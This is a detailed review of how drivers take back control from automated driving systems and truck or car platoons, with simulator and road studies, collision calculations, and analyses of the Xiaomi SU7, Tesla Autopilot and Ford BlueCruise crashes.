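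**Sleepiness.** *Highly automated driving* (Weinbeer, Baur and colleagues) tested 31 Audi employees on the A9 motorway in Germany. Each sat at a dummy steering wheel and pedals while a person behind a curtain drove the car. With relaxing music playing, 63% became extremely drowsy, after 42 minutes on average, meaning that they closed their eyes for 4 seconds or more or started to fall asleep. When a takeover request came, stylised brake lights lit up on the dashboard and the participants had to act out a lane change.

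Participants were no slower when sleepy. They took an average of 2.1 seconds to turn the wheel when alert and 1.7 seconds when extremely drowsy, a difference that could be due to chance. Only eight people supplied all the times for this comparison, and they had practised the response. Some made a startled sound when asked to take over, and the controls were dummies, so the study could not test whether they would have steered safely.

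*Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of earlier studies, suggests how to reconcile this result with the known dangers of tired driving. It lists fatigue and alcohol among the factors that affect control after a takeover, but not among those that significantly affect takeover time. A startled driver may grab the wheel at once and then steer too sharply, and would still score well on a test that records only the first movement.

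**Length of the automated drive.** In the test-track study, drivers took about half a second longer to take back control after 14 minutes of automation than after 4.5 minutes. The difference was 0.2 seconds without four drivers who failed to switch the automation off at the first attempt. They had clicked two buttons that they should have held down for 0.6 seconds. A simpler control might have prevented these delays.

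Researchers disagree about whether longer drives make takeovers worse. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that studies comparing drives of about 5 minutes with drives of 15 or 20 minutes found little effect on driving afterwards. Two studies with longer drives, one of which compared 10 minutes with an hour, found poorer control. These results may be compatible, since a few extra minutes might do no harm while an hour of inactivity does.

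Age had no consistent effect in the meta-analysis. This may be because older drivers move more slowly but are more cautious about becoming absorbed in something else, though the combined results can't confirm or rule this out.

### How well do people drive after taking over?

Aftereffects are ways that manual driving gets worse after a period of automation, such as late steering or weaving. They can continue after the driver has officially resumed control, so takeover time doesn't measure them.

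Large and colleagues found strong aftereffects in their simulator. On the first day, cars drifted on average more than 2 m to the left of the lane centre within 3 seconds of the takeover, and had not returned to their lane after 10 seconds. On the second and third days, drivers took about 8 seconds to return. By the fourth day they were staying in their lane, even though that day's takeover was unexpected. Large and colleagues suspected that the urgent alarm had made drivers concentrate harder.

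Eriksson cites an experiment by Merat and colleagues in which drivers needed about 40 seconds to regain stable control after the automation switched off without advance warning. A car travelling at 130 km/h would cover more than 1.4 km in that time.

The effects on the Swedish test track were much milder. All the drivers got through the cones without crashing, and on average they started steering slightly earlier after automation than after manual driving. Their average top speed rose from 65 to 68 km/h, probably because the car slowed while they found the accelerator and they then hurried to catch up with the car ahead. Peak sideways acceleration rose from 1.3 m/s² to about 1.5 m/s², far below the roughly 4 m/s² that would count as an evasive manoeuvre.

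Timing may explain much of the disagreement. In the simulator studies that Pipkorn and colleagues compared with their own, the request to take over came just as the obstacle appeared, so drivers coming out of automation had to find the wheel first, while manual drivers could steer at once. On the test track, the request came 5 to 7 seconds before the cones were visible, so most people already had control when they needed to steer. They had also practised the route through the cones.

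The test-track conditions therefore resemble a handover in which the system has advance information about roadworks. The simulator studies resemble one in which the system detects a broken-down car late and prompts the driver to take over at the last moment, when aftereffects would be most dangerous.

### Do simulators exaggerate the problem?

Simulators probably lengthen typical takeover times somewhat. Eriksson's median was about 1.5 seconds longer in the simulator than on the motorway. People may respond faster on a real road because the danger is real. A simulator without realistic motion also gives drivers less of the feedback they use to steer. Large and colleagues used a simulator that did not move, which may partly explain the drift they recorded. Some of the improvement during the week may have come from drivers getting used to the simulator.

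However, Eriksson's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simulator. The Tesla drivers had extra training and more experience of driver assistance. They switched the automation off with a stalk, the steering or the brake, while people in the simulator had to find a button on a touchscreen. The Tesla drivers were also supervising a system that might fail on a real motorway, and nobody had encouraged them to take their hands off the wheel. Any of these differences could have helped the Tesla drivers take over faster.

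Eriksson argued that simulators still reproduce the pattern of real takeovers, and reported a correlation of 0.97 between takeover times in the simulator and on the road. He calculated it after sorting each set of times from fastest to slowest. Two lists sorted this way nearly always correlate strongly, because both rise from beginning to end. The figure is therefore weak evidence that a person who is slow in a simulator would also be slow on the road, especially as different people took part in the two tests.

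Other comparisons show little difference between simulators and real roads. Weinbeer and colleagues found that alert people on the A9 took about 1.8 seconds to put their hands on the wheel, almost the same as in an earlier simulator study of a similar situation. Simulators may therefore be accurate for the first simple movements but less accurate for steering and braking. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study on German motorways in which every driver had stabilised the car within 5 seconds, though no emergency followed the takeover.

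Experiments of every kind may make drivers look better at taking back control than they are, although the usual objection is that simulators make them look worse. Participants know that researchers are watching and that a request to take over is likely. In Eriksson's tests a request came every 30 to 45 seconds, so people had little time to disengage from driving. Kuehn and colleagues gave their drivers automation that never missed a hazard or raised a false alarm, and told them so. In everyday use, a driver who has had months of trouble-free trips, or several false alarms, may respond more slowly.

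Road trials have a further bias because researchers must keep them safe. They choose calm situations, brief the drivers and put a second person within reach of the controls. Good results under those conditions do not show how an unprepared driver would handle a broken-down lorry at 130 km/h. Even so, one of the 12 Tesla drivers once took more than 15 seconds to resume control, so very slow takeovers also happen on real roads.

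Pipkorn and colleagues propose running the same test, with the same warning and obstacle, in a simulator and on a track. That would show how much a simulator changes the typical result. It would be less useful for studying the slowest drivers, because a slow takeover that happens once in 10,000 attempts is unlikely to appear in a test with 20 or even 60 people.

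## What happens when one vehicle in a platoon suddenly changes control mode?

If one car's automation stops working while the car ahead is braking, the two cars can touch within 1.3 seconds, before most drivers would have their hands on the wheel. If nobody is braking, the affected car slows down and the car behind reaches it in about 2.6 seconds. That is plenty of time for an automated follower to respond, but not for a driver who must take over first.

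### When the car ahead is braking

Suppose three cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with 5 m gaps. The first brakes at 6 m/s², and at the same moment the automation in the second disengages, so the second car continues at 30 m/s. The gap between them shrinks by ½ × 6 × t², so they collide after 1.3 seconds at a relative speed of about 7.7 m/s (28 km/h). If the two cars have equal mass, the delta-V is 3.9 m/s, which gives a 6% chance of a moderate injury or worse by Hitchcock's formulas and is just above his threshold for deaths.

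The second car would probably slow a little too, because nobody would be pressing the accelerator. If it decelerated at 1.5 m/s², the cars would collide after 1.5 seconds at a relative speed of 6.7 m/s.

Working automation would have prevented the collision. If the second car starts braking 0.15 seconds after the car ahead and brakes equally hard, it needs a gap of only 4.5 m. A driver would start braking later and would have to brake harder than the car ahead to make up for the delay. The table shows what happens if the second car holds its speed before braking at 8 m/s².

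| Braking begins after | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.15 s (automation) | No contact, gap stays above 4.7 m |
| 0.5 s | No contact, gap falls to 2 m |
| 0.81 s | Impact at 3.4 m/s |
| 1.07 s | Impact at 5.9 m/s |
| No braking | Impact at 7.7 m/s |

The limit is about 0.65 seconds, and people seldom react that fast. In a test-track experiment, 27 professional truck drivers took an average of 0.81 seconds to first react in the most critical situations. Zhang (2021), in *Taking Back the Wheel*, measured an average of 1.07 seconds in a simulator when the truck ahead braked shortly after drivers had resumed control. Those drivers already had their hands on the wheel and knew they were driving.

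A driver whose automation has just failed may not know that it has failed or that the car ahead is braking. In Zhang's study, truck drivers watching the road with their hands off the wheel took 0.78 seconds to start moving their hands after a takeover request, and 2.45 seconds to press the button that gave them control. The average driver's hands would still have been moving when the cars touched. Nobody had told these drivers to hurry, and a driver in danger might go straight for the brake, but the margin is so small that reacting faster would mostly reduce the impact speed rather than prevent the collision.

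The view from a following car makes the task harder. 4brad's *Whither Platooning*, a 2012 blog post about the SARTRE project, points out that a driver close behind a truck can't see the lane markings, and that in rain, spray covers the windscreen.

If the automation was also steering, the car may leave its lane in about the same time. On a bend with a radius of 1 km, a car that continues straight at 30 m/s is 0.9 m off its path after 1.4 seconds. The third car is in less danger if its automation still works, because it has been braking since the first car's warning.

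### When the affected car only slows down

A dropout in steady traffic can cause a collision even if nobody brakes. If the automation in the second car stops and nobody presses the accelerator, the car slows at 1.5 m/s². If the third car does not react, it catches up after 2.6 seconds and hits the second at a relative speed of 3.9 m/s. A petrol car in top gear might slow less, and an electric car with strong regenerative braking might slow more.

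An automated third car avoids a collision in this situation. If it begins to brake at 3 m/s² after 0.15 seconds, it loses about 3 cm of its gap before the speeds match. Even if the radio message never arrives and the car takes 1.5 seconds to respond using its own sensors, the gap shrinks by 3.4 m and the cars do not touch.

A person driving the third car with a foot near the brake could also react within 1.5 seconds, but might not notice the problem in time, because the gap shrinks by only 0.75 m in the first second and the brake lights ahead may be off because nobody has pressed the pedal. A person who was only supervising would probably react too late. Someone who took 2.45 seconds to react, the truck drivers' average, and then braked at 8 m/s² would still hit the car ahead at about 2.7 m/s.

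The driver of the slowing car is unlikely to prevent a collision either. Zhang also tested car drivers, and those who had been watching the road took 2.7 seconds on average to resume control and another second to press the accelerator. By then, an inattentive follower would already have hit the car.

Coasting is therefore a mild fault if only one car is affected. It is more serious if a shared software error switches off the automation in several cars at once. If one car then slows at 1.5 m/s² and the one behind it at 0.5 m/s², they collide after 3.2 seconds at a relative speed of 3.2 m/s, with no automation to prevent it.

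### Control changes that nobody intended

Automation can also switch on when the driver doesn't expect it. Suppose a driver is 45 m behind a platoon and presses the platooning button by mistake. The system starts closing the gap to 5 m. If the car speeds up at 1 m/s² and then slows at the same rate, this takes about 13 seconds, and halfway through the car is approaching the platoon at 6 m/s. A driver who thinks the car is accelerating out of control will probably brake hard, which is dangerous if another car has joined the platoon behind it.

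An unexpected change in steering is harder to correct because it happens faster. If the automation engages during a lane change, it may steer back towards the lane the driver is leaving. The driver then pulls the wheel the other way, and the car's path depends on how much force is needed to override the system.

Designers can make such mistakes less likely by requiring more than one condition to be met. In Zhang's simulator, the system engaged only when the vehicle was within an activation zone behind the leader. *Driver Situation Awareness and Perceived Sleepiness during Truck Platoon Driving* (Castritius, Schubert and colleagues, 2021) studied trucks on a German motorway. The trucks coupled only if the leading driver accepted a request from the following driver.

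A driver may also override the automation by accident, for example by resting a foot on a pedal while shifting in the seat. Pressing the accelerator enough to accelerate at 1.5 m/s² would make the car hit the one ahead after 2.6 seconds. In many systems, a light touch on the brake cancels speed control. If a touch slowed the car at 3 m/s² for half a second and the car then coasted, a following car that did not respond would hit it after 2.2 seconds.

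The car could ignore light or brief touches, but that would delay a driver who wanted control. It can also confuse people, as happened on the Swedish test track with buttons that drivers had to hold down. In a platoon it seems better to accept a firm brake press at once and treat anything gentler as a request, with the automation opening the gap before it hands over control.

### Drivers who are wrong about the mode

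Mode confusion occurs when a driver is wrong about which control mode is active. A driver who wrongly thinks the automation is on will do nothing, so nobody is driving, while one who wrongly thinks it is off may steer or brake against it.

In *Driver behavior in a emergency situation in the automated highway system*, de Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999) tested 20 people in a simulator. The participants drove normally and in an automated car, sometimes leading a platoon and sometimes following at a headway of 1 second or 0.25 seconds (7.5 m at 30 m/s). In one test the automation failed, and the driver had to take over speed control to keep the car from closing to 0.1 m behind the one in front. Only half the participants took over.

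With 20 people, the true share could be from about a quarter to three-quarters. Even three-quarters would be far too low for a safety backup. Inattention alone probably doesn't explain the result, because people rated this situation as riskier than any other in the experiment. Some may have sensed the danger and still expected the system to deal with it. That mistake is easy to make in a platoon, because the system normally closes up on the car ahead and stops just short of it.

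Automated driving also left participants less alert and took less effort, according to their own ratings and physiological measurements. De Waard and colleagues concluded that designers who expect failures, and expect drivers to deal with them, should not give drivers a passive role. They also wanted the car to show clearly whether the automation was on, and to make a failure impossible to miss.

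Zhang's professional truck drivers did better in a comparable test. In their last trial, the system failed unexpectedly and all of them avoided a stationary truck that suddenly came into view. They probably did better partly because they had no other task and were monitoring the road, and partly because a stationary truck is an obvious hazard, whereas a slowly shrinking gap is not. The comparison supports de Waard and colleagues' demand for conspicuous failures more than it shows that drivers are a reliable backup.

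In three trials of Zhang's second truck experiment, drivers made the opposite error and started to drive manually before pressing the button, while the automation was still on. Zhang excluded these trials because the drivers had not followed the instructions. On a real road, such a driver might feel the wheel resist, or believe the handover was complete when it wasn't.

The trucks on the German motorway had light strips on the steering wheel to reduce this kind of confusion. Blue meant the platoon was active, red meant it had ended and the driver must take over, and white meant the system was off. Colours on the wheel are easier to notice than a symbol on the dashboard, but a driver whose eyes are closed won't see either.

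### How quickly do drivers take over in a platoon?

In Zhang's main truck experiment, 22 professional drivers with an average of 28 years' experience used a moving simulator fitted with a truck cab. Each followed another truck at 80 km/h, 0.8 seconds (about 18 m) behind it. The automation steered and controlled the speed for four minutes while drivers watched the road, or for eight minutes while they used a handheld tablet or kept their eyes closed. A message and a sound then prompted them to take over whenever they felt ready.

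Eighteen car drivers did the same test at 100 km/h, with a gap of about 22 m. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Before the request | Truck: hands start to move | Truck: takes control | Car: takes control | Truck: further delay before accelerator | Car: further delay before accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 0.78 | 2.45 | 2.66 | 4.80 | 0.99 |
| Using a tablet | 0.91 | 5.53 | 4.43 | 8.06 | 1.42 |
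| Eyes closed | 1.89 | 5.42 | 4.26 | 7.92 | 1.28 |

In both groups, 95% of takeovers were complete within 8.5 seconds, and the slowest truck driver took more than 11. These times are similar to those for single cars, so being in a platoon does not seem to make people much faster or slower when nothing urgent is happening. But the short gaps between vehicles in a platoon leave drivers less time to take over.

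Drivers using the tablet noticed the request almost as quickly as those watching the road, but lost time putting the tablet down. Drivers with their eyes closed were slower to notice, and six of them also had to move their seats forward, which brought their average movement time to 5.7 seconds. One seemed to have fallen asleep and looked confused for the first few seconds. A system that measured only whether the driver had heard the alarm would miss most of these delays.

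Zhang repeated the experiment with another group of truck drivers and a tablet fixed to the centre console. On average, they took control 2.8 seconds sooner than drivers who had held the tablet, and nearly all of that difference came from having their hands free. A tablet holder may therefore save more time than a better alarm. It doesn't help a sleeping driver, however. The slowest takeovers in both experiments, at up to 13.3 seconds, were all by people who had their eyes closed.

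### What happens just after the handover?

In some trials of the first truck experiment, the leader braked at 5 m/s² for two seconds, starting three seconds after the driver had taken control. All the drivers avoided a collision, whether they had been watching the road or using the tablet. In the repeat experiment, the leader braked immediately after the handover, and one driver who had been resting with closed eyes reacted too late and hit it. One crash in 22 such trials is too few for a reliable rate, but it suggests that drivers are less likely to crash if they have a few seconds between taking control and having to react.

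Both experiments gave drivers a gap of about 18 m. With a 5 m gap at 30 m/s, if the leader braked at 5 m/s², the average driver would begin to brake with only 0.3 seconds left before contact and could not avoid the collision.

Steering was also less steady at first. In the first truck experiment, drivers' position in the lane varied most during the first ten seconds and then settled. This early variation was greater when drivers had been using the tablet or resting with their eyes closed, but the repeat experiment did not find that difference, so it may have been due to chance.

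Drivers may also keep too little distance for several minutes after an automated convoy ends. In a German simulator experiment, 19 people drove manually for 12 km, rode 33 km in an automated convoy at 100 km/h, and then drove another 12 km manually. In the convoy they were 8 m behind the car ahead, a headway of 0.3 seconds. When the convoy ended, the car ahead pulled away and the drivers chose their own distance.

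The drivers' average headway fell from 2.7 seconds before the convoy to 2.1 seconds afterwards, and some drove as close as 0.5 seconds (14 m). The effect wore off over about 10 km, or six minutes. A control group of 22 people who drove manually throughout left longer gaps as time went on, so tiredness or boredom doesn't explain the change. The convoy drivers may have become used to seeing a car close in front, or learned that nothing bad happened as a result.

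An average of 2.1 seconds is longer than the 1.4 seconds that drivers keep in ordinary traffic, so most of these people were in no special danger, though the few at half a second were. The control group drove later and in a different simulator, which weakens the comparison slightly, but Zhang's repeat experiment supports the same conclusion. Two minutes after leaving the platoon, truck drivers who had been watching the road or using the tablet were still following more closely than they did in normal driving.

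The German experiment also found more weaving after the convoy, but the control group showed the same increase, so driving for a long time was the more likely cause.

### Sleepiness and attention on a real motorway

The best evidence from a real road comes from truck platooning. Castritius and colleagues studied ten professional drivers in a two-truck platoon on the A9 between Munich and Nuremberg. A Level 2 system controlled the following truck. The drivers made 33 trips in the platoon and 20 in an ordinary truck, each lasting about two hours.

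Driving in a platoon did not make the drivers sleepier than driving alone. They rated themselves on a scale from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep), and the ratings rose by about the same amount in an ordinary truck, a leading truck and a following one. The highest rating at the end of a trip was 5.5, after driving alone. Before the trial the drivers rated their chance of falling asleep in the following truck as medium, and afterwards they rated it as low.

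This is reassuring for short trips with an attentive driver, but the conditions favoured alertness. A researcher sat beside one of the drivers, the equipment was new, and traffic and technical problems kept interrupting the platoon. One driver said eight or nine hours would "definitely be different". Castritius and colleagues also cite a simulator study in which truck drivers became sleepier than in manual driving only when the platoon was fully automated. A system that lets people stop watching may therefore make them sleepy in a way this trial could not detect.

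However, eye tracking showed that following drivers watched the road less once the trucks began to separate. While the platoon was cruising, they looked at the road ahead about 90% of the time, as they did when driving alone. In the first 30 seconds of a separation, that fell to 55%, and they spent 42% of the time looking at the display. The leading driver looked at the display nearly as much, despite having nothing to do during a separation. Castritius and colleagues warn that the whole platoon is effectively blindfolded if both drivers look down at the same time.

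The percentages are rough because only 57 separations, from a handful of drivers, gave usable recordings. But the pattern makes sense, since the display showed the distance between the trucks as a constantly changing number and the leading driver could barely see the follower in the mirror. Castritius and colleagues suggest projecting the information near the driver's view of the road and replacing the number with a simple scale.

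### How a platoon should release a vehicle

The experiments and the worked examples both suggest that the automation should widen the gap first, then confirm that the driver is ready, and only then transfer control.

Before its driver takes over, a car leaving the platoon must widen the gap ahead of it. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to start braking needs a 45 m gap at 30 m/s, assuming equal brakes. If the leaving car slows at 1 m/s² and then speeds up again at the same rate, the gap takes about 13 seconds to widen from 5 m to 45 m. The car behind must drop back further because it will soon be following a human driver. To leave 36 m, the gap for ordinary adaptive cruise control, it must fall 71 m behind its old position in the platoon, which takes about 17 seconds.

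The car can alert its driver at the start of this process. Most of the drivers in Zhang's experiments were ready within 8.5 seconds, so they would be waiting for the gap and could use that time to check the mirrors.

A button press is weak evidence that the driver is ready to take over, since the confused driver who had just woken up pressed the button too. A better check would combine hands on the wheel, eyes on the road for a few seconds and a small deliberate input. If the driver does not pass, the car can keep driving itself at the wider gap and repeat the request. If the driver still does not respond, the car needs to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

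When handing over control, the automation should hold the speed until the driver's foot is on the accelerator. Otherwise the car will coast, as the trucks in Zhang's study did for 5 to 8 seconds on average. Those drivers may have coasted deliberately to drop back, which is sensible when the road behind is empty but not when another truck is following. The car should then give a clear signal at the moment of transfer and alert the other cars by radio that a person is driving. Automatic emergency braking should stay on, and a warning about short headways would help during the next few minutes.

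In Zhang's simulated platoon, drivers instead received control at the platooning gap and then had to widen it themselves, which took 90 to 100 seconds in the first truck experiment. Their steering was therefore least steady when the truck ahead was closest. That was tolerable at 18 m and 80 km/h, but at 5 m and 108 km/h a driver would take over with a sixth of a second of headway.

During a slow release, the leaving car drops to about 6 m/s below the platoon's speed at one point, and the traffic behind has to slow as well. The wider gap may also tempt another driver to cut in before the handover is complete. Gentler braking reduces the disturbance but takes longer, so a planned exit should begin a kilometre or more ahead.

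### Failures that leave no time

This procedure takes 13 to 17 seconds, and the automation must keep working throughout. The table compares that with the time available in different situations when vehicles travel at 30 m/s with 5 m gaps.

| Event | Time available | What can prevent a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Planned exit | Minutes | Normal release |
| Sensors slowly losing sight in rain or fog | Often a minute or more | Normal release, started early |
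| Radio fails, sensors still work | Enough, unless the car ahead brakes hard | Automation widens the gap |
| Automation drops out, car coasts | 2.6 s | Automation in the car behind |
| Automation drops out on a 1 km bend | 1.4 s to drift 0.9 m | Backup steering |
| Automation drops out, car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² | 1.3 s, with braking needed by 0.65 s | Backup brakes and controller |
| Car ahead hits a solid object and slows at 10g | 0.3 s | Nothing at this gap |

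A driver can be useful in the first three situations and is probably too late in the others. Asking the driver to watch the road constantly improves the odds in the coasting case, but it does not bring a hands-off driver's response time below 0.65 seconds. A takeover request doesn't solve this, because the request uses part of the available time. It might even cause harm if it startles the driver into grabbing the wheel while a backup system is steering correctly.

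The backup therefore has to be a machine that lasts long enough for the release. If we allow 17 seconds to open the gaps and a little more for a slow driver, a second controller would need to steer and brake for at least 20 seconds after the first one failed. The car covers up to 600 m in that time. If the driver was asleep, the second controller would need to stop the car by itself.

This changes which cars can join a close platoon. Part of the original appeal was that followers could be simple, with a radio and perhaps a radar, because a professional driver in front did the difficult work. 4brad argued instead that platoon cars would have to be full self-driving cars, "able to handle disconnects and independent operation". That seems right at gaps of 5 m, because a follower that can't drive itself for 20 seconds needs a person to take over within one second, which people can't do.

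## What have real crashes shown about last-second handovers?

In the best-documented crashes, the driver regained control a few seconds before impact, less than a second before, or not at all. An attentive driver could usually have seen the hazard much earlier, so the late handover often came after a longer period in which both the car and the driver had failed to respond. These cars were driving alone, mostly with Level 2 assistance, so the crashes are evidence about handovers but not about platoons.

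### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China. The three people inside, all university students, died. CarNewsChina's *Xiaomi discloses logs after SU7’s fatal crash that killed 3 students* (2025) calls it the first reported fatal crash involving the company's car.

The SU7 was using Navigate on Autopilot, an assistance system that manages speed, lane changes and motorway ramps. According to Xiaomi, roadworks had closed part of the road and barriers diverted traffic into the opposite lane. The company published a timeline from the car's data, which Fortune (2025), Caixin Global (2025) and Carscoops reported in varying detail.

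| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Less than 20 minutes before the crash | The driver switched the assistance on |
| During the drive | The car issued alerts because the driver apparently wasn't holding the wheel |
| About 10:44 p.m., at 116 km/h | The car detected an obstacle, issued a warning and began to slow |
| Up to 1 s after the warning | The driver took over, steered 22 degrees left and applied 31% braking |
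| About 1 s later | The driver steered 1 degree right and increased the braking to 38% |
| 2 to 4 s after the warning | The car hit the barrier at about 97 km/h |

The time between the warning and the impact is uncertain. Carscoops' account implies at least two seconds, while KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts the impact three seconds after the takeover, or up to four seconds after the warning.

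Those two seconds determine whether the driver had a realistic chance of avoiding the crash. If the car slowed steadily from 116 to 97 km/h, it covered about 59 m in two seconds or 118 m in four. If the warning came two seconds before the actual impact and the driver had braked at 8 m/s² one second after it, the car would have hit the barrier at about 89 km/h. With three seconds' warning, it would have hit at about 42 km/h, and with four it would have stopped about 20 m short.

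The driver resumed control within about a second, while most distracted drivers in experiments take 3 to 8 seconds. But the car lost only 19 km/h before the impact, an average deceleration of 1.3 to 2.6 m/s², far below what good brakes can achieve on a dry road. The driver may not have understood what was ahead, or may have been trying to steer around it. Xiaomi's emergency call centre reached the car's registered owner, who was not driving, so it is also unclear how well the driver knew the system.

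Xiaomi gave its data to the police and said it would cooperate, according to TRT World's *China's Xiaomi SU7 EV crash under investigation as company shares data* (2025). It also denied that the car had caught fire spontaneously, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto Denies Claims 'Spontaneous Combustion' Caused Fire in Fatal SU7 Car*. The mother of one of the victims told China Daily how hard it would be to take over within two seconds, and the victim's father asked for a more detailed explanation. The city of Tongling set up a special investigation team, but Shen Xiaoge reported for Jiemian that the case was still open a few days after the crash, so the figures in the timeline are the manufacturer's own.

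### Tesla's Autopilot and the last second

*Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, examines 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles on motorways and similar roads. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact, which is the most widely quoted finding about late handovers.

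In the crashes with video, the danger would have been visible to the driver for an average of 8 seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes for which NHTSA had further data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before the collision. Forward collision warnings sounded immediately before impact in most of the 16 crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half.

The one-second figure is an average, so it doesn't show that Autopilot switched off in the last second of every crash. If Autopilot had disengaged half a second before impact in 15 crashes and 5 seconds before impact in another, the average would still be about 0.8 seconds. Fortune (2022) kept the words "on average", but The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* reported the finding as "at least 16 separate instances" of a disengagement within a second of impact.

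The finding also doesn't show that Autopilot switching off caused the crashes. A car travelling at 30 m/s is only 30 m from the obstacle one second before impact, and by then Autopilot had already failed to avoid it. Another second of automatic control would probably have changed little.

NHTSA's document gives no reason for the disengagements and contains no evidence that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off so that it could blame the driver. A driver's last-moment braking or steering could have ended automatic control in some cases, and the software may have reached a limit in others. Switching off a second early would not have hidden the crashes from NHTSA, because the agency's reporting rule covers crashes in which the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

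### Late reactions and accidental overrides

NHTSA later reviewed a much larger set of 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It published the results in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), after Tesla had recalled every model fitted with the system. In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these 211 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

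For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 s | 8 | 7% |

More than half the drivers therefore had at least 5 seconds. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes for which NHTSA could identify the driver's response, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. These figures cover only drivers who crashed, and leave out anyone who, for example, noticed a parked fire engine 8 seconds away and steered around it, so we can't use them to tell how often supervision fails.

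A different failure occurred in 55 crashes from the detailed part of the review. The driver seems to have cancelled the automatic steering without realising it, by turning the wheel hard enough to override it. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering, and it typically drifted out of its lane and off the road. In 43 of these cases, the car crashed less than 5 seconds after the override. NHTSA found another 56 crashes of this type in a less detailed review of later reports.

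Lu and colleagues had described this kind of gap in control. NHTSA blamed a combination of inattentive drivers and Tesla's design. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering, then switched its own steering off if the driver pushed harder. The competing systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer, then resumed lane-centring automatically. With those systems, a driver who nudged the wheel while reaching for a drink would be less likely to end up in a car nobody was steering.

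### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

In two separate crashes in early 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at night, and automatic control was still on at impact. Both cars were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways but requires them to watch the road. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives an unusually detailed account of what the drivers and sensors were doing.

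| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (120 km/h) | 72.4 mph (117 km/h) |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Braking or evasive steering | None | None |
| Change in the Ford's speed (delta-V) | 34.2 mph | 39.8 mph |

The delta-V figures are 46% and 55% of the impact speeds, close to the theoretical 50% for two cars of equal mass. Both Ford drivers suffered only minor injuries. In San Antonio, the driver of the stationary car died. In Philadelphia, the Ford hit a car that had stopped behind a broken-down one to help. The crash killed the helper, who was getting out, and the driver of the broken-down car, who was standing beside the helper's car.

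In the San Antonio crash, the driver was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. He had a clear view of the stationary Honda for about 400 m, or 12 seconds at his speed. In the last 5 seconds he glanced at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total, though another passage in NTSB's report gives the total as about one second. A driver ahead of him had seen the Honda and changed lanes in time.

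The Ford's driver-monitoring camera had alerted him twice in the last half-minute, but its software classed him as attentive during the final 5 seconds. The system issued an alert only after a driver had looked away for 5 seconds continuously, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver could watch the road for about 4% of the time and never receive an alert.

**Philadelphia.** NTSB estimated that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, around twice the state's legal limit of 0.08. The monitoring camera recorded her as looking at the road throughout the last 5 seconds. But an image from the same camera shows her holding what appears to be a phone just above the steering wheel, in line with the road, and the software could not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road.

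The Philadelphia car also recorded what its forward sensors detected. Two seconds before impact, they were tracking a moving car, probably one that had just swerved around the stopped vehicles. For most of the next second and a half they registered nothing ahead. They detected the stationary car only 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 15 m away. Even then, the system's confidence was 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and automatic emergency braking required a confidence of 5.

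A handover at that moment would have come too late to prevent the crash. Even with no delay, braking at 8 m/s² over the remaining 15 m would have reduced the speed only from about 115 to 101 km/h.

The cruise control was unlikely to help in either crash because Ford had designed it to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph (105 km/h). Its sensors could mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stopped car, and Ford wanted to avoid needless sudden braking, which is dangerous, particularly with another car close behind. But the owner's manual didn't mention this limit, so drivers had no easy way to know that above 65 mph they had to rely mainly on themselves to avoid a stopped car.

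The NTSB concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation and could have started to avoid the hazard had they been paying attention. It also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise and for letting them set a cruising speed up to 20 mph above the limit. Its recommendations to Ford include keeping emergency braking on, allowing less speeding, and detecting repeated short distractions and phones held in front of the driver. It asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring and crash recording, and the US transport department to issue guidelines for Level 2 systems.

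Ford told CNN that NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KVIA reported. This doesn't contradict NTSB's criticism, because a system can work as designed and still be unable to detect a stopped car in time. In the spring of 2026, NHTSA had three open investigations into BlueCruise, according to David Shepardson of Reuters.

### How the crashes differ

| Crashes | How automatic control ended | Time before impact |
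|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi SU7 | Driver took over after a warning | About 1 to 3 s |
| 16 Teslas at emergency scenes and roadworks | Autopilot gave up control | Under 1 s on average |
| 55 Teslas with accidental overrides | Driver's steering cancelled the automatic steering | Under 5 s in 43 cases |
| Two Fords with BlueCruise | It stayed on until impact | None |

Only the SU7 crash was clearly a typical late handover, in which the system detects a problem and prompts the driver with too little time left to respond. Earlier detection could have prevented it. To give the driver 8 seconds' notice at 116 km/h, the car would have had to recognise the closed lane from about 260 m away.

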